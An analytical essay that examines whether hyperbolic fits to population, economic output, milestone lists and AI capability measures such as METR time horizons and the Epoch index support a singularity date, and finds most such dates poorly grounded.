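The earliest dates forecast from economic output were too early, although output might seem a better guide than population because an economy can keep speeding up after families get smaller. In a 1976 article titled *Crisis around 2005 A.D.?*, the political scientist Rein Taagepera modelled population and technology driving each other. Three decades later, Korotayev, Malkov and others fitted a hyperbola to the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of world output from the year 1 to 1973. With an exponent of 2, the curve accounted for more than 99% of the variation and went to infinity on 23 July 2005.

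The curve fit the data closely, but its forecast was wrong. On a hyperbola with that exponent and date, world output would have grown by 6% a year in 1973 and by 20% in 1995. It actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of 3.7% a year. The data ended in 1973, after the fastest quarter-century of growth the world economy had known, and those last years strongly influenced the predicted date.

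Johansen and Sornette gave a later date, 2052 plus or minus 10 years, and said that population, world output and share prices all pointed to it. For output, they used the economist J. Bradford DeLong's estimates for the years 0 to 1998 and set the date at 2040, 2050 and 2060 in turn. The curve described the data quite well each time, so the output data did not determine the date. They also fitted the hyperbola to the logarithm of output, whereas Roodman and the Maddison fit used output itself, so the exponents can't be compared.

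The 2052 date came mostly from population data. A plain hyperbola had given 2078, so Johansen and Sornette added a wave that oscillates faster as the singularity approaches. The best fit then gave 2056, and a second solution gave 2079. They refitted the model to eight versions of the series, adding a recent estimate or dropping a few points from either end. All but the one that ended in 1970 gave dates compatible with 2052 ± 10.

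The plus or minus 10 years therefore measures how far the date moves when a few data points change, assuming the wave is real. It doesn't cover their own fits without a wave, which gave 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones share index and 2067 for the S&P index. With a wave, the Dow gave 2053, but only after they discarded most of the candidate fits, largely because those fits' parameters looked unlike those seen before earlier stock market crashes. Choices like these helped to produce the agreement between population and shares, which makes it weaker evidence.

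The Dow fit also predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it is still far below 100,000.

### Roodman's random histories

Roodman used a longer series of world output, from 10,000 BCE to 2019, and a more careful method. The series starts at $1.6 billion a year, an estimated 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400. Earlier forecasters had drawn a smooth curve and treated deviations from it as error. In Roodman's model, random shocks affect later growth, so a plague or a run of good inventions can shift the whole path by centuries. Roodman hoped this would make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

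Roodman simulated 10,000 histories of output from the start of the series, in the Stone Age, and another 10,000 from 2019. In the Stone Age runs, the median year in which output became infinite was 1527, though in some runs this happened before 3000 BCE and in others it had not happened by 5000 CE. In the runs from 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that output would never become infinite was one in 10⁶⁹.

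The probability of no explosion and the 16-year range both assume that the model's equation is right, so nobody should take that probability as one for the actual world economy. Roodman tested the equation by fitting it only to data before a given date and checking where the next real value fell among the simulated ones. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. All four values since 1990 were unusually low. If the equation were right, the percentiles would have been scattered evenly, without these runs of high and low values.

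Roodman also fitted a simple hyperbola to the data, and it reaches infinity in 2047. On this curve, output is $500 trillion ten years before the end and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, about 61 times as much, which implies an exponent β of about 1.8. The curve's growth rate in any year is β divided by the number of years left, which gives 6.4% for 2019, with 28 years left. The real economy had been growing more slowly, at 3.7% a year. Restarting the same kind of curve from that rate would put the singularity 49 years after 2019, in 2068, which is outside Roodman's own range. Roodman concludes that the infinities show a tendency towards instability, which could end in a collapse as well as an explosion, and does not treat 2047 as a forecast to plan around.

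### Was there ever a long hyperbolic trend?

All these fits assume that the figures for the distant past are informative. Garfinkel (2020) reviewed the data sets in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and found very little support for a hyperbolic trend from the beginning of farming to the twentieth century. Most premodern figures are extremely unreliable. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The best-grounded archaeological series are, if anything, weak evidence against the trend.

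Whether population growth appears to have sped up can depend on the estimate for the year 1. Suppose there were 4.5 million people in 10,000 BCE, 300 million in the year 1 and 600 million about 1,600 years later. Population then doubled every 1,650 years in the first period and every 1,600 in the second, so growth hardly sped up. If there were only 200 million people in the year 1, the doubling times become about 1,830 and 1,010 years, and growth sped up a great deal. Nobody knows the world's population in the Roman era well enough to choose between these estimates.

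Garfinkel's alternative is that growth rates rose once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, when economies changed from one kind to another. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a similar view, modeling world output as the sum of three exponentials, one each for hunting, farming and industry. If this is right, the modern acceleration was not part of a longer curve that could be extrapolated to a singularity date. Garfinkel also questions Kremer's model. With more recent data for one of its parameters, it may no longer predict hyperbolic growth, and it probably overstates how much innovation contributed to the growth of early farming societies.

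Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a long reply to Garfinkel, accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. But Christiano thinks that discarding them removes only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration, along with one of the main pieces against it. The data are best for the period since 1500, when growth clearly sped up over several centuries in a way that three exponentials fit badly. Three exponentials also need more adjustable constants, so they should be judged the worse model if they fit only as well as continuous acceleration. Christiano suspects that people take the idea of separate revolutions seriously mainly because history books are written that way.

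Roodman's test partly supports both sides. Three high values in a row in the nineteenth century fit the view that the Industrial Revolution was a real break, as Garfinkel says. But Garfinkel mainly disputes the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy, which is r = 2. Roodman's curve has an r of about 1.56 and still reaches infinity, so evidence against r = 2 does not rule out a singularity date. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth, which seems about right for the whole record but is too generous for the years before 1500.

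If growth sped up in a single jump in the past, another jump could still happen. Each of Hanson's three modes grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before, and a fourth could do the same. But a forecaster who relies on jumps has only two or three to learn from, which is too few to give a precise date.

### Two readings of the break after 1960

Everyone in this debate agrees that population growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s. They disagree about what to expect next.

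*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) gets singularity dates of 2027 and 2029 from lists of historical milestones, using curves much like von Foerster's. Korotayev sees no reason to expect technology to speed up by many orders of magnitude around then, and thinks the date is more likely to be an inflection point, after which the pace of change gradually falls. Johansen and Sornette had already noted that in nature, friction and limited size round off a singularity before it arrives, and that population growth peaked only 80 years before their date, about 4% of the two thousand years they studied.

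Yakovenko offers a reason why population growth began to fall below the hyperbola when it did. On a hyperbola with an exponent of 1, the time left before the singularity is 1 divided by the growth rate. Once that time shrinks to a human lifetime, staying on the curve would require changes faster than a human lifetime, so the pattern should break. This puts the break in the second half of the twentieth century, roughly when it happened. The explanation is incomplete, because population growth of 2.1% a year was still well below the biological limit, and people chose to have fewer children before reaching it.

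Johansen and Sornette took the slowdown in growth as a sign that the transition had begun. This interpretation is hard to prove wrong, because continued acceleration would also have confirmed the curve. The shape of the curve up to 1960 isn't enough to predict what comes after, which requires knowing why the curve had that shape.

In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander, drawing on conversations with Christiano, offered an explanation for why growth had stopped accelerating. In Kremer's model, a richer world feeds more people, who have more ideas, which make the world richer still. After about 1960, greater wealth mostly made people better off instead of more numerous. It also built machines, which could replace some of the missing workers but could not invent anything. Because more wealth no longer led automatically to more researchers, economic growth settled at a steady rate, and Alexander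 described the singularity as cancelled. But if AI systems can do research, money can buy more of them, and growth can accelerate again. They need not be much smarter than people, as long as a larger economy can pay for more research.

AI researchers would take the place of the population L in Kremer's third equation. If the world spends a constant share of its output on them, and output is proportional to technology A, then dA/dt is proportional to A², as in Kendiukhov's model.

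The decades since 1960 give some reason for doubt. Alexander acknowledges that a growing share of people have become researchers, which gave the world another, slower way to turn money into research. Growth still didn't speed up, perhaps because the easier discoveries had already been made. Roodman likewise notes that it has become more expensive to keep improving computer chips at the same pace. AIs doing research would face the same problem.

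Until AI does a large share of the world's research, Korotayev and Alexander have similar expectations: growth that no longer accelerates. Sixty years of steady growth therefore can't show which of them is right. Roodman is closer to Alexander, and calls AI the most plausible channel for another economic explosion if the long-run pattern continues.

Even if Alexander is right, the old dates don't apply to AI. Von Foerster's date depended on a feedback loop that worked through births and broke in the 1960s. If a new loop runs through AI, its singularity date would depend on when the loop closes and how fast technology is improving then. World population data from before 1960 contain no information about either, so an AI forecast near 2026 or 2030 gets no support from being close to von Foerster's date.

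## Do lists of historical milestones point to the same years?

In the early 2000s, physicists in Geneva and Moscow separately compiled lists of turning points in the history of life and humanity. Curves fitted to these lists give singularity dates of 2029 and 2027, both close to von Foerster's date. But other ways of fitting the same lists give dates from 2004 to 2038. Also, anyone who chose events spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale of the past would get the same kind of curve, whatever had actually happened.

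### From a list of events to a curve

A milestone list gives dates for major turning points, such as the origin of life, the invention of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution. It contains no measured quantity like population, so the forecaster has to derive one from the dates.

1. Take the interval from each event to the next.
2. Divide 1 by the interval, which gives a rate in milestones per year.
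3. Assign that rate to the date at which the interval began.
4. Fit a hyperbola to the rates.

The Geneva list, by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, puts the Industrial Revolution in 1775, modern physics (with electricity, radio and the car) in 1900, and nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA in 1950. The intervals between these three milestones are 125 and 50 years, so the rate rises from 0.008 to 0.02 milestones a year.

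The method counts every milestone as one unit, so the Internet counts as much as the origin of life. Modis defends this by choosing only the most important events and treating them as equally important. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) defines an event's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the time until the next one.

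Modis published the list in 2002, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used 27 of its milestones in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Those 27 run from the first stars, 10 billion years ago, to the Internet. Alexander Panov presented the Moscow list in 2003. Its 20 events run from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Korotayev fitted curves to both lists in 2018.

- Modis and Kurzweil: rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003, with R² = 0.9989
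- Panov: rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01, with R² = 0.9991

R² is the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, here measured on logarithmic scales. The exponents are almost exactly 1 and the numerators are close to 2, so both curves are roughly 2/(t* − t). Milestones therefore come about once every thousand years when the singularity date is two thousand years away, and about once a century when it is two hundred years away. Each interval between milestones is about half of the time left before the singularity date.

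### How the last interval sets the date

Suppose that each interval is q times shorter than the one before, and that the last completed interval lasted d years. The intervals still to come add up to

d/q + d/q² + d/q³ + … = d/(q − 1)

This calculation is the earlier sum of ever-shorter doublings, with milestones in place of doublings. The singularity date is the date of the last event plus d/(q − 1), where d is the gap between the last two events. Once the forecaster has chosen q, the result depends only on the dates of those two events.

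Panov estimated that q was 2.67. The table applies this value to different pairs of final events.

| Last two events | Interval | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| 1830 and 1950 | 120 years | 2022 |
| 1950 and 1991 | 41 years | 2016 |
| 1991 and 2012 | 21 years | 2024.6 |
| 1991 and 2023 | 32 years | 2042 |

The events of 1830 and 1950 are Panov's second industrial revolution and information revolution. Turchin used them to get 2021, a year earlier than the exact sum, and then replaced them with 1991 and 2012, when the boom in neural networks began, to get 2024.6. If the AI milestone is 2023 instead of 2012, as Modis now thinks, the singularity date moves to 2042, because each year of delay in the final event delays the singularity by q/(q − 1), or 1.6 years. With q = 2, the events of 1991 and 2012 would give 2033 instead of 2024.6.

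Panov fitted a steadily shrinking series of intervals to the whole list of 20 events and got 2004, with an uncertainty that Turchin puts at 15 years. Korotayev fitted a hyperbola to the rates from the same events and got 2027.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) got different dates again in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*. They made the curve pass exactly through the last rate on each list, so their method is equivalent to the formula above. Panov's list gave 2016, plus or minus 3 years, and Modis's gave 2058, plus or minus 18. The second date should be about 2038, because they counted Modis's dates back from 2020, but Modis had counted from 2000. They conclude that estimating a reliable singularity date is almost impossible.

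Bellina and colleagues also argue that the singularity comes from treating time as continuous. Their model instead steps from one milestone to the next and puts the next two in 2045 and 2065, the second of which is after the supposed singularity. But each interval in their sequence is about two-thirds as long as the one before, so even infinitely many intervals add up to a finite time, and the sequence still ends shortly after 2100.

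### Why R² is so close to 1

An R² of 0.999 is weaker evidence of a law than it sounds, because it mostly reflects the enormous range of the data. The rates on the Modis list go from one milestone in 6 billion years to one in 45 years, a factor of more than 100 million. Over that range, even large errors barely lower R². Korotayev's curve typically misses a rate by about 21%. It implies a wait of 64 years for the next milestone after 1900 and 39 years for the next after 1950, but the waits on the list are 50 and 45 years.

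The two axes are also related by construction. The vertical axis is 1 divided by the time from one event to the next, and the horizontal axis is the time from that event to the singularity date, t* − t. The next event has to come before the singularity, so no point can fall below the line 1/(t* − t). A point can lie far above the line only if two milestones come very close together, and people who compile such lists usually merge them into one. The points from any list with two or three events for every factor of ten in time will therefore lie near a straight line on log-log axes.

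The high R² is also weak evidence for the date. The table shows the results of fixing the singularity date in advance and refitting a curve to the 26 rates on the Modis list.

| Singularity date | R² | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.9986 | 24% |
| 2029 | 0.9989 | 21% |
| 2060 | 0.9988 | 22% |
| 2100 | 0.9984 | 25% |

Moving the date from 2029 to 2100 lowers R² by only 0.0005. As with any hyperbola, only the last few points carry much information about the date. If the errors were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from the early 2000s to about 2070. Even that range is only a rough guide, because neighbouring intervals share an event, and dating that event too late would make one interval too long and the next too short.

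### Kurzweil's charts and Modis's later position

Kurzweil plotted the time to the next event against the time before the present on log-log axes, and called the acceleration exponential. Korotayev points out that an exponential fits these data badly. He adds that Kurzweil drew a hyperbola a few pages later to explain mathematical singularities, without noticing that it was the same curve. Korotayev also could not find the source of the data for one version of the chart. Kurzweil's well-known date of 2045 didn't come from a fit to the milestones.

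The most persistent critic of these charts is Modis, who supplied the data for one of them. His *The Singularity Myth* calls Kurzweil's book one of the most serious on the subject but says it lacks scientific rigour, particularly careful data checks and estimates of uncertainty. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) adds that Kurzweil relied on correlations close to 1, which don't show that a curve fits. Two straight lines, one nearly flat and one nearly vertical, are perfectly correlated, yet neither describes the other. Kurzweil had fitted an exponential to US economic output with a high correlation, but an S-curve fitted three times better by chi-squared, a measure of the distance between curve and data.

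S-curves are easy to mistake for exponentials early on. Modis calculates that the two differ by less than 15% until the S-curve has covered 13% of the way to its ceiling.

Modis then applied the same comparison to the milestones, plotting the complexity each one added against its number on the list. If the curve on this plot is exponential, each interval is shorter than the last by a constant factor, here about 2.1, so the curve is a hyperbola in calendar time. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinitely many by about 2022. Modis had seen none of them and took this as evidence for an S-curve, which predicted the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078.

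In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) updates the list, counting the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet. This was 14 years after the first milestone predicted by the exponential curve and 10 years before the first predicted by the S-curve, so neither prediction was accurate. Modis still holds that the pace of change has peaked, and now expects the next milestone between 2050 and 2052, with longer and longer gaps after that.

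The data don't yet show a peak. On the new list every interval is shorter than the one before, and the last three are 55, 44 and 28 years. The intervals are shrinking more slowly than before, but the forecast that they will start to lengthen comes from choosing a symmetrical curve. Modis's S-curves have been too pessimistic before. In 2012 Modis expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population in ten years. By 2023 about two thirds of the whole world was online.

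A hyperbola can also fit the new milestone. With q = 2, the events of 1995 and 2023 put the next milestone in 2037 and the singularity in 2051. Modis expects the next milestone around 2051. These forecasts clearly differ, but testing them requires agreement on what counts as a milestone, and there is none. Korotayev's curve implies four milestones since 1995, in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, while Modis counts only one. Turchin would accept deep learning as the milestone for 2012 and considers the Covid pandemic as a candidate for 2020.

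### Schmidhuber's list and the historian of 1525

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber gives another list of milestones, along with reasons to distrust it. He starts with computing. Wilhelm Schickard built a mechanical calculator in 1623, Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer about two centuries later, the theory of computing and the first working computers came about a century after that, and the World Wide Web came another half-century later, in 1990. If the intervals keep halving, they shrink to zero around 2040.

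Schmidhuber then extended the pattern to all of human history, measuring time in lifetimes of 80 years before 2040.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39,000 BCE | modern humans spread from Africa |
| 128 | 8200 BCE | agriculture and permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BCE | first high civilisations and writing |
| 32 | 500 BCE | Greek democracy and science |
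| 8 | 1400 | voyages of exploration and the Renaissance |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment and first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | second industrial revolution |
| 1 | 1960 | first commercial computers and spacecraft |
| 1/2 | 2000 | personal computers and the Web |

Schmidhuber assumed the date 2040 rather than fitting it to data. He repeatedly halved the time remaining until then and found an important event near each resulting date, within a margin of about 10%, except for 2020, which was still in the future. For the earliest entry, that margin is about 4,000 years.

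Schmidhuber warned readers to be sceptical of the pattern he found. He was born in 1963 and could not expect to live long past 2040, so wanting to see history converge might lead him to pick out patterns that fit. Kurzweil's list has a similar weakness, because the historians behind it are all modern and may share the same bias.

A historian in 1525 could have used the same method. Western printing arrived around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. The second interval is half the first. If intervals kept halving, the remaining ones would add up to 24/(2 − 1) = 24 years, so the historian would have put the convergence date around 1540.

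Schmidhuber suggests that milestones may seem to speed up because people give equal space in memory to longer and longer stretches of the past. The period between two and four lifetimes ago gets about as much attention as the period between four and eight lifetimes ago, though the second is twice as long. History books written this way will always show important events speeding up towards the reader's own time.

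Modis raised the same possibility in 2012, after someone said that the list should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He doubted that people a thousand years from now would know what either was. He has since mostly set the objection aside, because people are unlikely to forget the handful of most important events, and because the S-curve forecast depends mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten much. This answers the concern about missing older milestones, but people may still overrate recent ones.

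### What the memory objection predicts

In a null model, the pattern in such lists comes only from the people who made them. Someone writing in year P picks milestones spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale of time before P, so that each event is q times as long ago as the next.

1. An event a years ago is followed by one a/q years ago.
2. The interval between them is a − a/q, or a(q − 1)/q.
3. The rate is 1 divided by that interval, or [q/(q − 1)]/a.
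4. Since a = P − t, the rate is C/(P − t), with C = q/(q − 1).

This is a hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1. The only assumption is that something worth listing happened in every stretch of history. The singularity date is P, the year the author was writing. When q = 2, the numerator is 2, which is close to both of Korotayev's values. Twenty-seven events spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10 billion years ago and 5 years ago would give a q of 2.28 and a numerator of 1.78.

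Events spaced perfectly evenly on a logarithmic scale give an R² of 1, but 27 events scattered at random on that scale would still give about 0.97. The real lists are more regular than that, so random choice alone doesn't explain them. Deliberate spacing can explain them, and Modis's method encourages it. For the 2025 list, Modis sorted 128 suggested events into time bins that get geometrically wider further into the past, then merged each cluster into a single milestone. Bins like these tend to produce milestones evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale.

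The null model predicts the dates less well. It puts the singularity in the year the list was compiled, but Korotayev's dates are 25 to 30 years after Modis and Panov compiled their lists. One likely reason is that people hesitate to call a recent event a turning point. The Modis list has nothing between 50 years ago and 5 years ago, where even spacing would have put two events. Leaving out recent events lengthens the last interval, which pushes the date later. Panov's own fit, which gave less weight to the final interval, produced a date of 2004, one year after he presented the list.

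### Do separate lists answer the objection?

The best reply is that Modis and Panov worked separately and got the same curve. Neither knew about the other's work, and their bibliographies had no sources in common. Modis used Western sources in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were Russian works and 9 more were Russian translations. Korotayev had serious doubts about how both men had chosen and dated their milestones, and began to take the lists seriously only after fitting them.

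The lists also differ. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov lists seven, and few of them match. For example, Modis includes the first flowering plants and the first orangutan, while Panov includes a reptile revolution and the start of standardised stone tools.

These differences rule out copying, but Modis and Panov could still have shared a habit of spacing events roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. That would produce hyperbolas with an exponent near 1 even if their lists had no event in common. Korotayev was more impressed by the matching exponents than by the matching dates, but the null model guarantees the exponent. The numerators are similar because both authors chose between two and three events for every factor of ten in time. The dates are similar partly because the two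 were writing within a year or so of each other. Korotayev doesn't take the closeness of the dates too seriously either, and says there is "a very high degree of coincidence here".

The weak overlap makes the lists less convincing as measurements. If two instruments record the same earthquakes, they should agree on when the earthquakes happened. Modis and Panov agree on the overall spacing but mostly list different events. That is easier to explain if every period has many possible milestones and each author picked a few.

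Korotayev checks the milestones against population data, which come from outside the lists. Alexey Fomin calculated that world population grew by a factor of about 2.8 from each of Panov's human milestones to the next, close to the factor by which the intervals shrank. Korotayev concludes that milestones and population belong to a single process. But population was roughly inversely proportional to the time left before a date in the 2020s, so it would multiply by a constant factor between events on any list evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale ending near that date. Fomin's result therefore confirms that population grew hyperbolically, but doesn't confirm that the milestones are real.

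None of this rules out that history has sped up. Farming societies certainly changed faster than those of the early Stone Age. But a list compiled in 2000 would show hyperbolic acceleration towards about 2000 whether or not history had sped up. Lists from other centuries would be a better test. If history converges in the late 2020s, a careful author writing long ago should have found roughly the same date, whereas the null model predicts a date soon after the time of writing. Korotayev mentions one early attempt, in 1909, by the American historian Henry Adams, whose two versions of the calculation gave 1921 and 2025.

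## Are compute, data and AI capabilities growing faster than exponentially?

Measured AI capabilities have grown faster than exponentially since about 2023. Computing power and training data, the main inputs, have grown exponentially at a fairly steady rate since the early 2010s. The capability data don't show whether growth is still accelerating. A one-time increase in the growth rate, around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, fits the data about as well as continuing acceleration, but only continuing acceleration could lead to a singularity date.

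### Computing power and data

Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the long-run growth of computer performance curves upwards. In a 2007 history of computer performance, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computers had improved on hand calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, with a major break in the trend around the Second World War. In 2011 Béla Nagy and colleagues studied long records of how well machines store, transmit and process information, and concluded that performance had grown faster than exponentially. These findings are compatible, because a break from slow to fast growth and a smooth acceleration both produce an upward curve.

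The trend in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system, has a similar break. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that training compute doubled about every 20 months until around 2010 and about every 6 months after that. In 2024 the group estimated that it had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, which is very fast but not faster than exponential.

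A shorter series had given a much higher growth rate. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. If that rate had continued for another six years, the largest systems of 2024 would have used about 280 times as much compute as they would have with 4.5-fold annual growth.

Training sets for language models also grew exponentially, by a factor of about 3.7 a year according to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate. Epoch AI also estimated that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest openly documented training sets of 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. If they kept growing at the same rate, they would reach 300 trillion in a little over two years. Human text therefore can't support hyperbolic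 growth in training data for long. Progress won't necessarily stop when the text runs out, because developers can reuse text, generate more with AI or train on tasks that a computer can check.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of AI capabilities is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score.
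2. It pays skilled people to do them and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses estimates.
3. It runs each AI system six times on every task.
4. It fits a curve for the system's chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve has the form

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

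Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is one hour and β is 0.6. The system then succeeds at 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is 12 minutes.

METR then plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date. The slope of the best-fitting straight line gives the doubling time.

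A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI systems usually finish them several times faster. A system's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of similar length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, as a new contractor would, so someone who knew the code well might need much less time.

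### From seven months to 3.6

When Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March, they found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up in 2024. In August, the AI researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated shorter doubling times for the most recent models in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons in January with 228 tasks instead of 170. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the latest figure, 3.6 months, in METR's 20 November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

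| Source | Period | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | 6.1 |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 up to August | 4.4 |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 6.4 |
| METR, January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 | 4.3 |
| METR, January 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | 2.9 |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | latest trend | 3.6 |

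A doubling time of seven months multiplies horizons by about 3.3 a year, and one of 3.6 months by about 10. This difference overstates how much changed between the two reports, because METR's January 2026 estimates from a single set of results ranged from 6.4 to 2.9 months depending on the starting year. Later starting years gave shorter doubling times, as expected if growth has sped up. But the November figure is longer than the 2.9 months METR had already reported for models since 2024, so the successive estimates don't show a steadily shrinking doubling time.

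The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, it was 5.4 months on the old tasks and 4.3 months on the new ones. The trend became steeper because the new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

For the same reason, a trend should not combine horizons from different sets of tasks. In January, METR put Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 5.3 hours. The November 2026 report put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Combining the two results would give a doubling time of about five months, considerably longer than METR's own figure.

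*METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post about the January update, also put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on scored tasks) took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. The November figure still corresponds to tenfold growth a year, so growth had not slowed by then.

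### How good are the measurements?

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. An error that affects every task equally shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time.

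An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests, for example, that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the human times for those tasks too short and the horizons of the best AI systems too low. METR has not released the data needed to check this. Its human data is also weakest for the longest tasks. In the January update, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. It later warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on those tasks.

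Equal percentage increases in the time a task takes humans may not be equal increases in its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI systems. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

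This would have inflated the earlier growth rate rather than the recent one. Horizons crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, at an hour, doubling about every 5.7 months. Over the next nine months, up to Claude Opus 4.5, they doubled about every 3.7 months, even though each doubling was now harder. Fithian's result therefore strengthens the case that progress sped up in 2025, though the comparison rests on only two pairs of noisy measurements.

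All of this concerns tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR's November report also included tasks that need judgement, and the models did worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so a trend in checkable tasks may not carry over to tasks like choosing a research direction.

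### Epoch AI's index and its change of pace

Time horizons come from a single set of tasks, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each AI system by finding the values that best fit all the results. This can place two systems on the same scale even if they were evaluated on different tests.

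Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It compared eight kinds of curve on each measure by fitting them to the early data, checking their predictions for the next six months, then adding another data point and repeating the process. This is a harder test than closeness of fit, because extra constants that only help a curve follow past noise make its predictions worse.

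Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. For any one measure, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines.

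Progress on WeirdML had not sped up. The benchmark gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, so Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may be less general than it looks.

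One of the eight curves was a hyperbola, but a more extreme one than those discussed so far. Epoch AI fitted it to the logarithm of the time horizon, so the logarithm itself went to infinity as 1 divided by the time left. The ordinary hyperbola C/(t* − t)^β, applied to the horizon in hours, rises much more gently and was not among the eight. METR had tested a hyperbola on its own horizons for models released between 2019 and March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better, but those models came out before most of the recent speed-up.

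The pace may have changed again since then. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's unreleased models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the assessment as finding that Anthropic's scores on the capabilities index had risen about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

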